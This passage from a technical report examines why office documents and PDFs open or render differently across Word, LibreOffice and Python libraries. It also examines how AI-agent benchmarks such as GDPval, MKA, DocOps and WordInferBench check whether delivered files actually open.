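Microsoft's own programs also sometimes differ in which files they can open. In another thread republished by Lightrun, a developer followed Microsoft's instructions for adding an image with the Open XML SDK, and the resulting document opened in Office 365 Online but not in desktop Word. *Corrupted document after using Patcher with version 8.4.0* (adiRandom, 2024) describes a document that opened in Google Docs but failed in both Microsoft Office and Apple Pages. In *Corrupted Word Documents caused by Malformed OpenXml when saving* (2022), a user could consistently make the then-current version of Word save a document that it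 couldn't reopen.

### Files that Office opens and other software rejects

Plain schema validators produce the most predictable false rejections because they don't process compatibility markup. In the forum thread *Missing Namespaces*, a validator checking a workbook flags markup that Office routinely writes. It reports an AlternateContent element in a drawing as an invalid child and an Ignorable attribute in another part as undeclared.

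The validator is still worth running, though. In Lightrun's *Add validator (Nonconformance to Office Open XML schema)*, developers ran a schema check on the output of their document-writing library. It raised a false alarm about Ignorable, but it also flagged an attribute on the page margins and a shading element that they could find no reference for, and they removed both. A verifier that skipped schema checks would have missed these two real faults, but requiring an empty error list would make it reject sound documents.

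Libraries also reject files that users consider sound. LabVIEW, a program for running laboratory instruments, can export measurements as Excel workbooks, but the Python library openpyxl fails to load some of them. In *Error when reading LabView-created Excel file*, an openpyxl developer replies that the file is broken because it contains an invalid fill element, which describes a cell's background. The background doesn't affect the measurements, but the invalid element still prevents openpyxl from loading the workbook. Another user in the thread was producing many thousands of these workbooks and needed to read them in Python. Opening such a workbook in Excel and saving it again often fixes the problem, because Excel rewrites the styles.

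Even the same library can accept a file in one installation and reject it in another. The user in *KNIME Openpyxl* could load a workbook with openpyxl in an ordinary Python installation, but the same code failed inside KNIME, a data-analysis program. The error message gave "some invalid XML" as the cause. The two installations may have had different versions of openpyxl or of the libraries it depends on.

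Office programs from other makers have the same difficulty. Apache OpenOffice's *Open MS WORD 2007/2010 XML .docx fails, opens Filter Selection Dialog* describes a .docx that OpenOffice did not recognize as a Word document. The program asked the user to choose a format from a list, but none of the Microsoft formats worked.

The developers of xlrd, a strict library that reads the older .xls format, ask users not to report failures on corrupted or non-standard files. PSI's *Replace xlsx by OpenPyXL* quotes them as saying that Excel opening a file "does not mean it is a valid xls file". They are right about the standard, but a client who works in Excel has no reason to care whether a file that opens there meets it.

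### What a repair prompt does

When Excel finds a fault it may be able to work around, it reports a problem with some content and offers to recover as much as it can. If the user agrees, Excel loads what it can read, removes or rewrites the rest, and lists the changes, such as a removed drawing or repaired formulas. Word makes a similar offer but doesn't list the changes, so the user has to find any losses by reading the document. PowerPoint may substitute a blank slide for one it could not read.

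The repair happens in memory, so the file on disk does not change until the user saves the recovered version. A colleague who receives the original will see the same prompt.

The explanations are often useless to users. Adi (2021), in *Error when opening Excel file generated by openpyxl*, read Excel's repair log and learned nothing about the cause. The workbook sometimes opened normally, but once the error prompt had appeared, it kept appearing until Excel recovered the file. Opening this workbook successfully once would therefore have been weak evidence that it was sound.

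Word sometimes refuses to open a document and offers no recovery. In *Important Document Corrupted* (2013), a user with a deadline got an "Unspecified Error" at line 2, column 18969 of word/styles.xml and believed that days of work were gone. That part of the document holds formatting. The text is stored in a different part, so it may have been undamaged.

An error message from Word doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing from the document. In *Word .docx created using python-docx + python-docx-template results in eror*, Word reported an error in a generated document at line 0, column 0, which isn't a real location. The document opened and looked fine when the user continued, but a client would still have seen the warning before the first page.

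Word can also discard content from a file that has no fault. Some older documents contain custom XML tags around their text. Microsoft changed Word after a United States court ruling in December 2009. Microsoft's *The file contains custom XML elements which are no longer supported* explains that updated versions open these documents but remove the tags. In this case, the message tells the user what kind of content Word is removing.

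### How often PDF readers and validators disagree

Researchers have measured on a large scale how PDF readers disagree. Roughly 60 PDF viewers are in active use, according to Galois' *Room for Disagreement*. For *On the correctness of electronic documents* (2018), Kuchta, Lutellier and colleagues randomly sampled 2,313 PDFs from about 230,000 collected from US government websites. They opened each one in eight readers, including Acrobat Reader, Firefox and Chromium, and compared the first pages. At least one reader displayed the page differently for 314 files, or 13.5 percent. In 128 of those, only one of the eight readers differed from the rest.

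The researchers didn't know how each file's author had intended it to look, so they treated a rendering as correct if at least five readers produced it. More than half of the 314 files had a font difference, typically because the PDF relied on a font it didn't contain. The readers themselves caused other differences, including 26 cases of missing images from a single bug in MuPDF.

The true rate of disagreement in the collection was probably higher, because the researchers compared only the first page of each PDF, and the average PDF in the sample had 28 pages. But the count also includes harmless differences, such as colored highlighting on form fields. The PDF readers are from 2016 or earlier, and developers have since fixed at least some of the bugs.

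Lehtonen and colleagues, who work on Finland's digital preservation service, tested validators on the same collection. They used JHOVE, a validator popular with archives; Ghostscript, which interprets PDF files and can rewrite them; and a tool from the Xpdf reader. At least one of the three reported an error or warning in 30,346 of 229,597 files, or 13 percent. The researchers set aside 2,033 that Ghostscript could not convert cleanly. For the remaining 28,313, the programs agreed remarkably little:

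| Program | Files with an error or warning |
|---|---|
| JHOVE | 19,597 |
| Xpdf | 8,638 |
| Ghostscript | 4,187 |
| All three | 30 |

Only one program reported a problem in about 86 percent of the 28,313 files. Much of this is because the programs check for different faults. JHOVE's most common message was about an improperly formed date, which it reported in 12,503 files. Neither of the other programs reported this fault, which is unlikely to affect how a page looks.

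The researchers then had Ghostscript rewrite the files, and 24,785 of them (87.5 percent) passed all three programs. But a file could pass even though the document had changed. The researchers compared 42 documents with the originals by eye and found changes in 15. Seven had some text that readers could no longer select, four had a changed font, and one had pages rotated by 90 degrees. A separate conversion to PDF/A produced 17,907 files that passed the same three programs, but veraPDF, a validator for PDF/A, rejected 558 of them.

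The PDF Association, the industry body for the format, found that software libraries that read PDFs also gave different results on its data-integrity rules, partly because of "permissive processing".

### Should software accept damaged files?

Programmers have argued since the early internet about whether software should accept faulty input. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited the internet's first technical standards, recommended that software be strict about the messages it sends and tolerant of the ones it receives. This robustness principle is best known as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept." Many engineers credit it with helping the internet grow, because programs written from imperfect specifications could still communicate.

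*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) argues against applying the principle broadly. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, published it as RFC 9413. If existing software accepts a faulty message, the programmer who caused the fault gets no sign of it and releases the program. Once that program is widely used, new software has to accept the same fault to be compatible with it. The fault eventually becomes part of the format in practice, although no specification mentions it. If most software rejects the message, the programmer discovers the fault early and fixes it.

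One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty field. The specification allowed such a message, but browser makers had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

For example, LibreOffice accepted Chris's workbook without a warning, so a developer without Excel would have had no reason to look for a fault.

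The opposing argument is that people need to read their documents, even damaged ones. Kuchta and colleagues reported a damaged PDF to the developers of Poppler, a library that several PDF readers use. The developers agreed that the file was broken but decided that Poppler should display it anyway, since its key parts were intact, and proposed a change to the software. OpenOffice users have also asked for damaged files to open. In Apache OpenOffice's *Issue 126339*, an OpenDocument text file was unreadable because an attribute was duplicated in one place in content.xml. Anyone who knew how to open the package and delete the duplicate could recover the whole document. Other users objected when the issue was marked as resolved, because their own files still would not open.

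Thomson and Schinazi accept that their position assumes people can update the software on both sides, and that flexibility can help where people write the input themselves, as with web pages. The Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation. Documents are a good reason for that doubt, because the sender of a faulty network message can correct the program and send the message again, but nobody can go back and correct the program that wrote a report ten years ago.

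A middle course is to specify what software must do with input it doesn't understand, which Thomson and Schinazi prefer to leaving each programmer to guess. Ignorable is an example, because every program that follows the rule skips the same markup. The standard has no comparable procedure for recovering a damaged package, so Word, LibreOffice and the Python libraries each handle one differently.

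Strictness is much easier to justify for a newly made file than for an old one. The agent that made the file is still working on the task, so if it gets an error message, it can try again. A client with a damaged file from a former colleague can't have it remade and needs the most forgiving program available.

### Valid files that software reads only in part

A program can also miss content in a file that has no faults. Li tested ten widely used text extractors, and every one either left out something that Office displays or included something that Office hides.

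Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured the effect on answers about Word documents. They converted documents with several extractors, gave the resulting text to a language model, and asked it questions from the Office Comprehension Benchmark. Scores here are rounded to whole numbers and run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the answers met every requirement. Requirements are weighted by importance. "Plain text" is extraction without formatting, and the last column gives scores for the researchers' own parser.

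| Word feature | Questions | Plain text | Docling | Unstructured | docx2python | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 143 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| Text | 59 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Fonts | 24 | 8 | 31 | 29 | 60 | 75 |
| Hyperlinks | 16 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Layout | 14 | 36 | 20 | 7 | 71 | 82 |
| Document properties | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Comments | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
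| Highlighting | 9 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 | 89 |
| Footnotes | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All questions | 326 | 63 | 72 | 67 | 81 | 96 |

All the extractors did well on ordinary text and tables, which make up most of the questions. The zeros occur because Word stores footnotes, headers, footers and document properties in separate parts, so a program that reads only the body of word/document.xml misses them. The researchers' parser at first missed them too. They discovered this by running this benchmark, and fixing it raised their total from 85 to 96, so the final score partly reflects tuning to the test. Several rows also have very few questions.

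In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to list the requirements that authors had marked in red or with a highlight in 76 real policy documents. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of marked requirements that are listed. A perfect list scores 1. The model scored 0.690 with their own parser, 0.586 with docx2python (which keeps colors), 0.150 with Docling and 0.075 with plain text.

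Docling's text lacked the colors, but the model still listed some requirements as marked. It wrongly included 4.3 percent of the unmarked requirements, about four times the rate with the researchers' parser. Such marks are common, appearing as red text or highlights in about a third of the 6,462 policy documents that the researchers scanned.

Plain-text extraction lost the changed value completely in 16 of 28 tracked changes, and in three it returned only the value the reviewer had replaced. The documents were valid, and the extractors reported no errors.

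## Do graders check whether a file opens?

Most graders never open an agent's file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Language-model graders and verifiers usually read it with LibreOffice or Python libraries, which can open some faulty files that Word rejects. Human experts may well use Microsoft Office, but the main accounts of their work don't name the program. The clearest exception is WordInferBench, whose scoring software opens every document in Word and gives a zero to any that won't open.

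In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), human experts compared work by AI models with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Google DeepMind's *MKA* uses a language model as its grader. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verifier for each of 210 document tasks. *VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Microsoft Office does some of the grading in the exam benchmark *Mind the Gap* and all of it in WordInferBench (Ding and colleagues).

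| Benchmark and grader | What opens the file | If the file doesn't open | Would the grader notice a repair prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, human experts | Main account names no program | No stated rule; the file would probably lose the comparison | Only in Microsoft Office, and the ranking would not record it |
| GDPval, automated grader | Main account names no program | No stated rule | Unclear |
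| MKA, language model | LibreOffice, Python libraries or direct reading of the XML | No stated rule; the model judges what it can read | No |
| DocOps, verifiers | Document libraries | The task fails | No |
| OSWorld tasks in Office Online, comparison code | Code that compares the file with a correct version | No stated rule | No, but Microsoft's software wrote the file |
| Mind the Gap, scoring program | Open XML SDK, with Office for some checks | No stated rule | Not reported |
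| WordInferBench, scoring program | Word 2024, controlled by a script | The file scores zero | Not reported |

### What human experts notice

In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the work. The main results cover 220 tasks. Three experts graded each of a model's three outputs per task, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

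The description of these comparisons doesn't name the applications the experts used. The instructions that Patwardhan and colleagues later wrote for GPT-5 include a warning that some characters "render poorly on some people's computers", so the graders' computers may have differed too. If they did, one expert could have seen an error message when another didn't.

A file that failed to open would probably rank below the professional's work and count as one loss, the same as a readable report with a weak argument. The experts also wrote down their reasons, which the researchers grouped by type. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The experts clearly noticed when there was no usable file, since they often faulted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for promising a file and not providing it, or for using the wrong format.

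A repair prompt is easier to overlook. The expert clicks "Yes", the document opens, and they spend the rest of the hour on its contents. Even an expert who remembers the prompt may not mention it, because their task is to judge which piece of work is better. If the grading form had included a question about error messages, experts could have answered it in a few seconds.

Other experts then rated the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", where "bad" meant unfit for use. The scale had no level for a file that didn't open, and its examples of bad work were irrelevant or incoherent answers. A workbook that didn't open would presumably have been rated "bad", but the published figures don't separate such files from workbooks with incoherent content.

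The Remote Labor Index is more informative because it counts corrupt, unusable and empty files separately. But that count doesn't show how many of the other files opened only after a repair.

GDPval also has an automated grader, a model trained to make the same kind of comparison as the experts. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. These figures are almost no help in judging whether the grader notices files that won't open. If 2 percent of comparisons depended on such a file, a grader that got all of them wrong would lose only 2 percentage points of agreement. The experts also disagreed with one another 29 percent of the time, and that figure doesn't separate differences in taste from differences between their computers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

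### How a language model grades with LibreOffice

MKA has 200 tasks, and in 153 of them the main deliverable is an office artifact: 45 PDFs, 42 Word documents, 34 slide decks and 32 spreadsheets. Grading works as follows:

1. The agent announces that it has finished and lists its files. The harness checks that each one exists, so an empty file named report.docx would pass.
2. A second agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, receives the files, the first agent's final message, the task and a rubric with 71 criteria on average. It doesn't receive the task's input files, because the rubric already contains the expected values.
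3. The grading agent inspects the files. Its instructions recommend converting office files to PDF with LibreOffice and looking at the pages. To check styles or formulas, it can use python-docx, python-pptx or openpyxl, or read the XML directly.
4. It passes or fails each criterion and gives a written reason. The score is the share of criteria passed, weighted by importance.

The document with the renamed prefix, which LibreOffice opens and Word doesn't, could get full marks because the grader never uses a program that would reject it. The harness accepts the file because it exists. LibreOffice converts it to PDF, and the pages look right. If a criterion requires a particular heading style, python-docx finds it.

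The grader is even more lenient because it can read the XML directly. If a document is too damaged for LibreOffice to open, the grader can unzip the package and search the main part for the expected figures. A client who double-clicks the file would see only an error message. The instructions don't specify whether content recovered this way should count.

Most of the warnings in the instructions are about wrongly failing a good file. They tell the grader that python-docx's ordinary list of paragraphs leaves out text in tables, headers and text boxes, and that a blank total may come from the software rather than the agent. If a Word document is one page over the limit after conversion, the grader should still pass it, since LibreOffice may need more pages than Word. These precautions are sensible, and *MKA* describes the problems with Python libraries as a common cause of wrong failures. The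 instructions don't warn that a file can look fine in LibreOffice but fail in Word, or ask the grader to test it in Word.

The instructions also include a shortcut for counting slides that can give the wrong number. The grader should list the slide files in the ZIP archive, a method that the instructions describe as "100% reliable", but the common python-pptx workaround for deleting a slide leaves its file in the package. If an agent cut a 12-slide deck to 10 this way, PowerPoint would show 10 slides and the grader would count 12. If the limit were 10, the grader would wrongly reject the deck.

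The agent that does the work has the same tools as the grader. Its container includes LibreOffice and Python libraries for office files. The agent can convert its pages to images before submitting them, which helps it find cut-off text or an empty chart. But if LibreOffice tolerates a fault, the agent and the grader will both miss it.

Some other benchmarks give their graders less access to the file. According to the comparison in *MKA*, APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, has a language model judge each criterion but doesn't combine rendered pages with inspection by code. SpreadsheetBench 2 combines the two only in part.

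### What 96.2 percent agreement shows

Google DeepMind's researchers compared the language-model grader with human experts on 50 of the tasks, using one deliverable for each. Three experts graded every deliverable, and the grader scored it three times. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.2 percent of judgments, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8 percent.

When the model was wrong, it was more often too lenient than too strict. It passed a criterion that most of the experts had failed in 2.4 percent of judgments, and failed one that most had passed in 1.4 percent. The wrong passes made up 7.1 percent of the criteria that the experts had failed. They usually happened because the model gave credit for a value that wasn't the agent's final answer, or accepted the right content without a required label.

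The agreement figure is good evidence that the model can judge whether a file contains the right values and fields, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether the file opens. This is partly because *MKA* doesn't say which applications the experts used. If they used LibreOffice or looked at PDF copies, they would have missed the same faults as the model.

Suppose instead that the experts used Word and it could not open one of the 50 files. They would have had to fail every criterion for that file. If the model had passed 70 percent of those criteria, that file alone would have lowered average agreement by 1.4 points. Wrong passes came to only 2.4 points, and the researchers attribute most of them to other causes. So few of the files, and perhaps none, can have been completely unusable in whatever program the experts used.

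These figures would not reflect repair prompts, because none of the criteria cover them. If Word repaired a document and all its content survived, the experts would mark the same criteria as the model and agreement would be 100 percent, even though the client would see a warning first.

The sample is also small for detecting a rare fault. If 2 percent of files caused a prompt, a sample of 50 would include one such file on average and would have a 36 percent chance of including none. The researchers also limited the comparison to the more heavily weighted criteria and caution that the result may not apply exactly to minor formatting checks.

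Even rare failures could affect the ranking of models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3 percent overall on MKA and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9, a difference of 1.4 points. If Office couldn't open four more of one model's 200 deliverables than of the other's, and those four would otherwise have earned average scores, counting them as zero would lower that model's score by about 1.4 points. There is no evidence that either model has this problem, but MKA has no gate like the usability checks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal, and its grader wouldn't detect the failures anyway.

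### Verifiers that read files with document libraries

Each DocOps task has its own verifier, which runs after the agent finishes. It checks the file's structure, looks for required wording, and confirms that certain parts of the original are unchanged. One task asks for spending totals in a workbook. Its verifier requires formulas in two cells, so an agent can't just type in the correct numbers. It then calculates the expected totals from the data, such as 9,125 for maintenance. In a PowerPoint task, the verifier requires a real table and rejects text boxes arranged to look like one.

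Jiang and colleagues write that their verifiers inspect files through "document-native libraries", which read the structure of a .docx or .pptx file directly, without relying on a picture of the page. Using these libraries is different from opening the file in its native application. The verifiers in the published excerpts use python-docx and python-pptx commands, and none of the excerpts shows them opening a file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint.

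If the agent doesn't deliver a file, or an error or timeout interrupts the run, the task fails. So does a file that the library can't load. To test the verifiers, Jiang and colleagues took 36 correct outputs and damaged each one in five ways:

| Deliberate fault | Faults caught, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 |
| Damaged document structure | 33 |
| Unwanted change elsewhere in the file | 34 |
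| Missing file | 36 |
| Corrupted file with the correct extension | 36 |

The perfect result for corrupted files is less impressive than it looks, because a verifier has to load a file before it can check anything, so it will almost inevitably fail one that its library can't load. A file that loads in Python but not in Office would be a harder test. Renaming the prefix in each Word document would have created such files. The verifiers would probably have passed every one, because python-docx would have loaded them with the right headings and text.

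A computer science PhD candidate also reviewed 128 of the verifiers' decisions and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were wrong passes and three were wrong failures. One verifier passed a deck with its slides in the right order although the agent had changed the size of every slide. Another failed a document because it expected a particular kind of page break in the XML, even though the agent had correctly removed a blank page. The reviewer was also supposed to judge whether the output was valid, but Jiang and colleagues don't say which program the reviewer used for this.

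Wu and Wu state this limit more explicitly in OfficeEditBench. Their table of what a successful parse does not establish includes opening in the native application and recalculation.

The risk is lower when Office writes the file itself. OSWorld's office tasks were originally for LibreOffice. Nguyen and colleagues loaded the same documents into the online versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint and kept the 64 tasks that worked there (36 for PowerPoint, 18 for Word and 10 for Excel). The agent edits the document by clicking and typing in the browser, then downloads the result. The grader compares the download with a correct version and scores it 1 or 0.

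Like python-docx, this comparison doesn't test whether a file opens. But the agent never edits the XML directly, so it can't rename a prefix or omit a content type. An agent that wrote the same file with a Python script could make either mistake, and comparison code that checked only the text and shapes could still give the file a score of 1.

OSWorld's code for comparing slide decks passed some wrong decks and failed some correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues made its thresholds stricter to fix the first problem and added handling for unusual slide structures to fix the second. Both corrections concern whether a deck matches the correct version, not whether PowerPoint opens the file.

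### Graders that use Microsoft Office

WordInferBench tests formatting, and a document must open in Word 2024 to earn any points. This requirement is a side effect of the grader using Word, which it does mainly to read formatting accurately. A heading can be bold because its style is bold or because someone selected the text and made it bold. The XML differs, but Word returns the same value in both cases. The grader reads the final values from Word for the agent's document and the correct version, converts them to the same units and compares them.

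A file that won't open gets zero, which affects the benchmark's accuracy score more than its pass rate. Suppose an agent had to change ten properties and got eight right. It would fail the task whether or not the file opened, because a pass requires all ten. Its accuracy score would normally be 80 percent, but would drop to zero if Word couldn't open the document. The published averages don't separate these zeros from the zeros of agents that opened the right document and made the wrong changes.

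Even a grader that uses Word can miss a repair, because a script can suppress the repair prompt. Ding and colleagues don't report whether their grader suppressed it, or whether it set Word to repair documents while opening them.

The same researchers tested whether GPT-5.5 could identify formatting changes from screenshots. They showed it the pages before and after each change and asked which of 81 listed properties had changed. About 74 percent of its answers were right, but it found only 35 percent of the changes. It usually noticed colors and bold text and often missed fonts and line spacing. A grader that only looks at pages would have the same difficulty, which is one reason to combine images with code, as MKA does. Neither method replaces opening the file in Word, because a LibreOffice screenshot shows only that LibreOffice could open the document, and the XML shows only what the document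 contains.

The exam benchmark's scoring program reads most properties with the Open XML SDK and uses Office only for certain charts and complicated formatting. Reading a file with the SDK doesn't run the SDK's validator, and *Mind the Gap* doesn't describe a validation step.

It also doesn't say what score a file gets if Office can't open it. The program awards points for each criterion separately, so a damaged document might lose only the points that depend on Office. For example, the SDK could confirm the page margins, fonts and number of table rows in a document that Word can't open. Those points would still count unless the program fails the whole task when a file doesn't open.

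An Office prompt could also stop the scoring program, because a script that controls Office can be left waiting until someone clicks a button. The program has a limit of 60 seconds per task, so a file that triggers a prompt might end as a timeout. The researchers don't report how many timeouts occurred or how they scored them. Their success rates of 98 and 99 percent for Claude Code and Codex count programs that ran without an error, so they don't show how many files opened.

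There is better evidence that the scoring program rarely rejects good files. The researchers collected solutions to all 200 tasks from online communities of people preparing for the exam. These scored 95.5 percent on average, and 89 got full marks. The researchers inspected the lowest-scoring solutions and found real mistakes in each, such as a wrong font size or a missing part of a chart. The exam is about Microsoft Office, so the candidates probably made their files in it. The scoring program could work well on such files and still be too lenient with files that an agent built from XML.

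Both benchmarks need a Windows computer with Office installed. WordInferBench sets up a new Windows 11 virtual machine for every attempt. MKA runs its agents and grader in Linux containers, which are easy to start and copy, but desktop Office doesn't run on Linux. An update can also change the scores an Office-based grader gives. The exam's researchers promise the same score for the same document only if the versions of Windows and Office, the fonts and the regional settings stay the same.

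A benchmark could keep its Linux grader and open the finished files in Office afterwards. For MKA this would mean 108 Word documents, slide decks and spreadsheets per model, plus any extra ones that agents deliver. Claude Fable 5.2 took 83 minutes and cost about $35 per task on average, so a few seconds in Office would add very little time or cost.

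## Why can a valid file look or calculate differently on another computer?

A Word document contains text, measurements and the names of fonts, and the program that opens it works out where each line and page ends. A slide deck fixes the position of each text box but not of the words inside it, and a workbook may contain formulas that no program has calculated yet. The same valid file can therefore look different or show different values on two computers. A grader may then mark an agent down for a problem that the grader's own software caused, or approve a page that looks different on the client's computer.

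### Missing fonts

If a document specifies a font that the computer lacks, the program substitutes another one, usually with letters of a different width. Suppose a report has 400 lines and fills nine pages at 45 lines per page. If the substitute font is 5 percent wider, the same text needs about 420 lines and runs onto a tenth page. If the agent typed the page numbers in the contents list instead of having the program generate them, some will then be wrong. On a slide, where text can't continue onto another page, the last line may run out of its box.

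Graders that run on Linux usually lack Arial and Calibri, because Linux systems don't include them. Two free fonts can replace them, Liberation Sans for Arial and Carlito for Calibri. These fonts are metric-compatible, which means their letters have the same widths as the originals, so lines normally break at the same words, although the letter shapes differ slightly.

Even when a replacement font matches the original's widths, LibreOffice and Word can space lines differently, and any character missing from the replacement comes from a third font with its own widths. Many fonts, including most of those that companies commission for their brands, have no metric-compatible replacement. Carlito doesn't match the widths of Aptos, which Microsoft chose in 2023 to replace Calibri as Office's default font.

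Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval's automated grader had most of the metric-compatible fonts but lacked some fonts used in the human professionals' files, so those files looked different from how they would on a computer with the fonts installed. Because of this and three other limitations they list for the grader, they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading. Three of the 12 were programming tasks that needed languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how many of the other nine involved fonts.

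The limitation may also have favored the models. OpenAI's models worked with the same software packages as the grader, and probably with the same fonts, so their reports were more likely to look as intended. A professional who used a company font could lose a comparison because a line broke differently on the grader's computer.

A grader can easily detect font substitution. After converting a document to PDF, it can run pdffonts, a program that lists the fonts a PDF uses, and compare the list with the fonts the document specifies. If the document specifies Aptos and the PDF contains DejaVu Sans, the PDF's page breaks are not good evidence of where the pages would break in Aptos.

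The client's computer can lack fonts too. Some Office fonts are cloud fonts, which Office downloads the first time someone uses them. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains that Office doesn't download them in Protected View, the read-only mode in which it opens files from the internet and some email attachments. Word substitutes another font, or may show black boxes in place of the text if it can't find a suitable one. (Black squares also appeared in many of GPT-5's PDFs in GDPval.) Once the client clicks "Enable Editing", Word can download the right font, and the page breaks may move.

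### Embedding a font

Word can copy a font into a document. It stores the font as a separate part of the package and refers to it in the document's font table, so Word on another computer can use the font without installing it. PowerPoint has a similar option, but Excel doesn't.

The font's license may not allow embedding. Each font file has a setting for this. Some makers allow embedding for any purpose, some only for viewing and printing, and some not at all, and Word won't embed a font whose setting forbids it. To keep the file small, the author can embed only the characters that the document uses. The document then looks right until the client adds a name with an accented letter that wasn't in the original.

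In their instructions for GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues recommend Noto Sans and Noto Serif as fonts that are available on all platforms, and tell the model to embed any other font. Embedding is harder than it sounds because python-docx and python-pptx have no function for it, so an agent would have to use LibreOffice's embedding option or add the font to the package by hand. The Noto recommendation is also questionable. Noto is free, but a client with Windows and Office may not have installed it, and a deck that uses it without embedding it could then look different on the client's computer. Arial is a safer choice for an agent that has to deliver an editable file.

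PDFs largely avoid the problem because the programs that create them normally embed the fonts. When they don't, the same differences appear, as they did in many of the PDFs that Kuchta and colleagues compared.

### A SUM formula with no result

Suppose a worksheet lists three monthly costs, 1,200, 1,500 and 900, in cells B2 to B4, and an agent uses openpyxl to write =SUM(B2:B4) in B5. openpyxl can't calculate, so it stores the formula with an empty place for the result:

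```
<c r="B5"><f>SUM(B2:B4)</f><v></v></c>
```

When Excel opens the workbook for editing, it adds up the costs and displays 3,600. If the user saves, Excel writes the cached value into the file:

```
<c r="B5"><f>SUM(B2:B4)</f><v>3600</v></c>
```

Until that happens, any program that only reads stored results will find nothing in B5. openpyxl itself can't supply the total. Its *Simple usage* page explains that a script can load either the formula or the value stored when Excel last read the sheet. With data_only=True, which selects the stored value, B5 returns None, Python's word for no value. Clark told a user on the openpyxl mailing list that anyone who changes a file with formulas has to pass it through an application such as Excel to get the formulas' values.

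The loss can also affect cells that an agent didn't edit. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, a user changed two numbers on one sheet with openpyxl and then read a different sheet with pandas, a Python library for data tables. The formulas on that second sheet came back as missing values, although pandas had read the original workbook fine.

XlsxWriter, another Python library, stores a zero instead of leaving the result empty. According to XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas*, it also sets a flag for spreadsheet programs to recalculate all formulas when they open the file. Programs that can't calculate will display the zeros, and the documentation lists Excel Viewer, PDF converters and some mobile apps as examples. The client may find a zero more confusing than a blank, since a zero can be a real total.

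An out-of-date result is even harder to notice. Suppose Excel saves the workbook with a total of 3,600, and an agent then edits the XML directly to change the last cost from 900 to 1,400. The total should now be 4,100, but the file still contains 3,600.

| How the workbook was saved | Stored total | Excel, with editing enabled | A program that only shows stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpyxl wrote the formula | None | 3,600 | Blank |
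| XlsxWriter wrote the formula | 0 | 3,600 | 0 |
| An agent changed a cost in the XML | 3,600 | 4,100 once Excel recalculates | 3,600 |
| Excel recalculated and saved | Current total | Current total | Current total |

In the third row, even Excel may show the old total at first, because it doesn't recalculate all workbooks when it opens them. The agent can avoid this by setting the same flag that XlsxWriter sets.

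Excel itself very occasionally stores a wrong result. In *Calc*, a discussion in LibreOffice's bug tracker, Rathke (2018) traced one complaint about differing values to incorrect results that Excel had saved in a workbook. Recalculating corrected them.

### Protected View, phones and converters

A client who downloads a workbook or receives it by email may first see it in Protected View, where Excel shows the stored results without recalculating them. Programmers regularly complain about this. Karagic, in *formulas in excel spreadsheet do not calculate until enable editing is clicked*, describes a workbook that displayed zeros in Excel 2010 until the user clicked Enable Editing. Jagusz (2020), in *Fill Worksheet with data and refresh formulas*, also saw old values in Protected View and asked how to recalculate before saving. Clicking Enable Editing usually fixes the problem, but Microsoft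 notes that an administrator's rules can stop users from leaving Protected View.

Excel's web version can also show formula cells as blank. In *All cells with Formulas showing up blank in read-only view*, ChartreuseBison (2019) described sharing a workbook with colleagues, who saw blanks even for simple formulas. Pressing F9 to recalculate made the values appear. Another user suspected that the workbook was set to manual calculation.

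Google Sheets has its own calculation engine, so it can fill in a missing total when a user opens the workbook as a spreadsheet, but a preview in an email or file-storage app may only show what the file contains. XlsxWriter's documentation doesn't list the mobile apps that show zeros, and such apps change often, so a developer whose clients read workbooks on their phones should test the apps those clients use. Apple's Numbers may not open a file at all. In *file unusable in MacOS Numbers after opening with openpyxl*, a user loaded a workbook with openpyxl and saved it without making any changes. Excel opened the new copy, but Numbers, which had opened the original, did not.

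LibreOffice can calculate formulas, but a setting determines whether it does so when it opens a file. For Excel files, the choices are to never recalculate, always recalculate or ask the user, according to LibreOffice's help for version 26.2. In *Calc*, a 2017 request to change the default, gtimur wrote that it had been "never" since version 4.0. In 2021, a user reported that LibreOffice ignored the flag for recalculating on loading, and that this affects people who use the program to convert workbooks to PDF. Without recalculating, LibreOffice could convert an XlsxWriter file to a PDF that shows zeros where Excel would show the right totals.

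If a total is blank in the converted PDF, or openpyxl returns None, *MKA* tells its language-model grader to read the formula or calculate the result itself before deciding that the value is missing. This keeps the grader from wrongly failing a workbook whose total a client will see in desktop Excel. But the grader may then pass a workbook that shows the client a blank in a phone preview. The instruction also doesn't mention zeros or out-of-date results. A zero from XlsxWriter looks like the agent's answer, so a grader that relies on the PDF could fail a correct workbook.

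### Formulas or fixed numbers?

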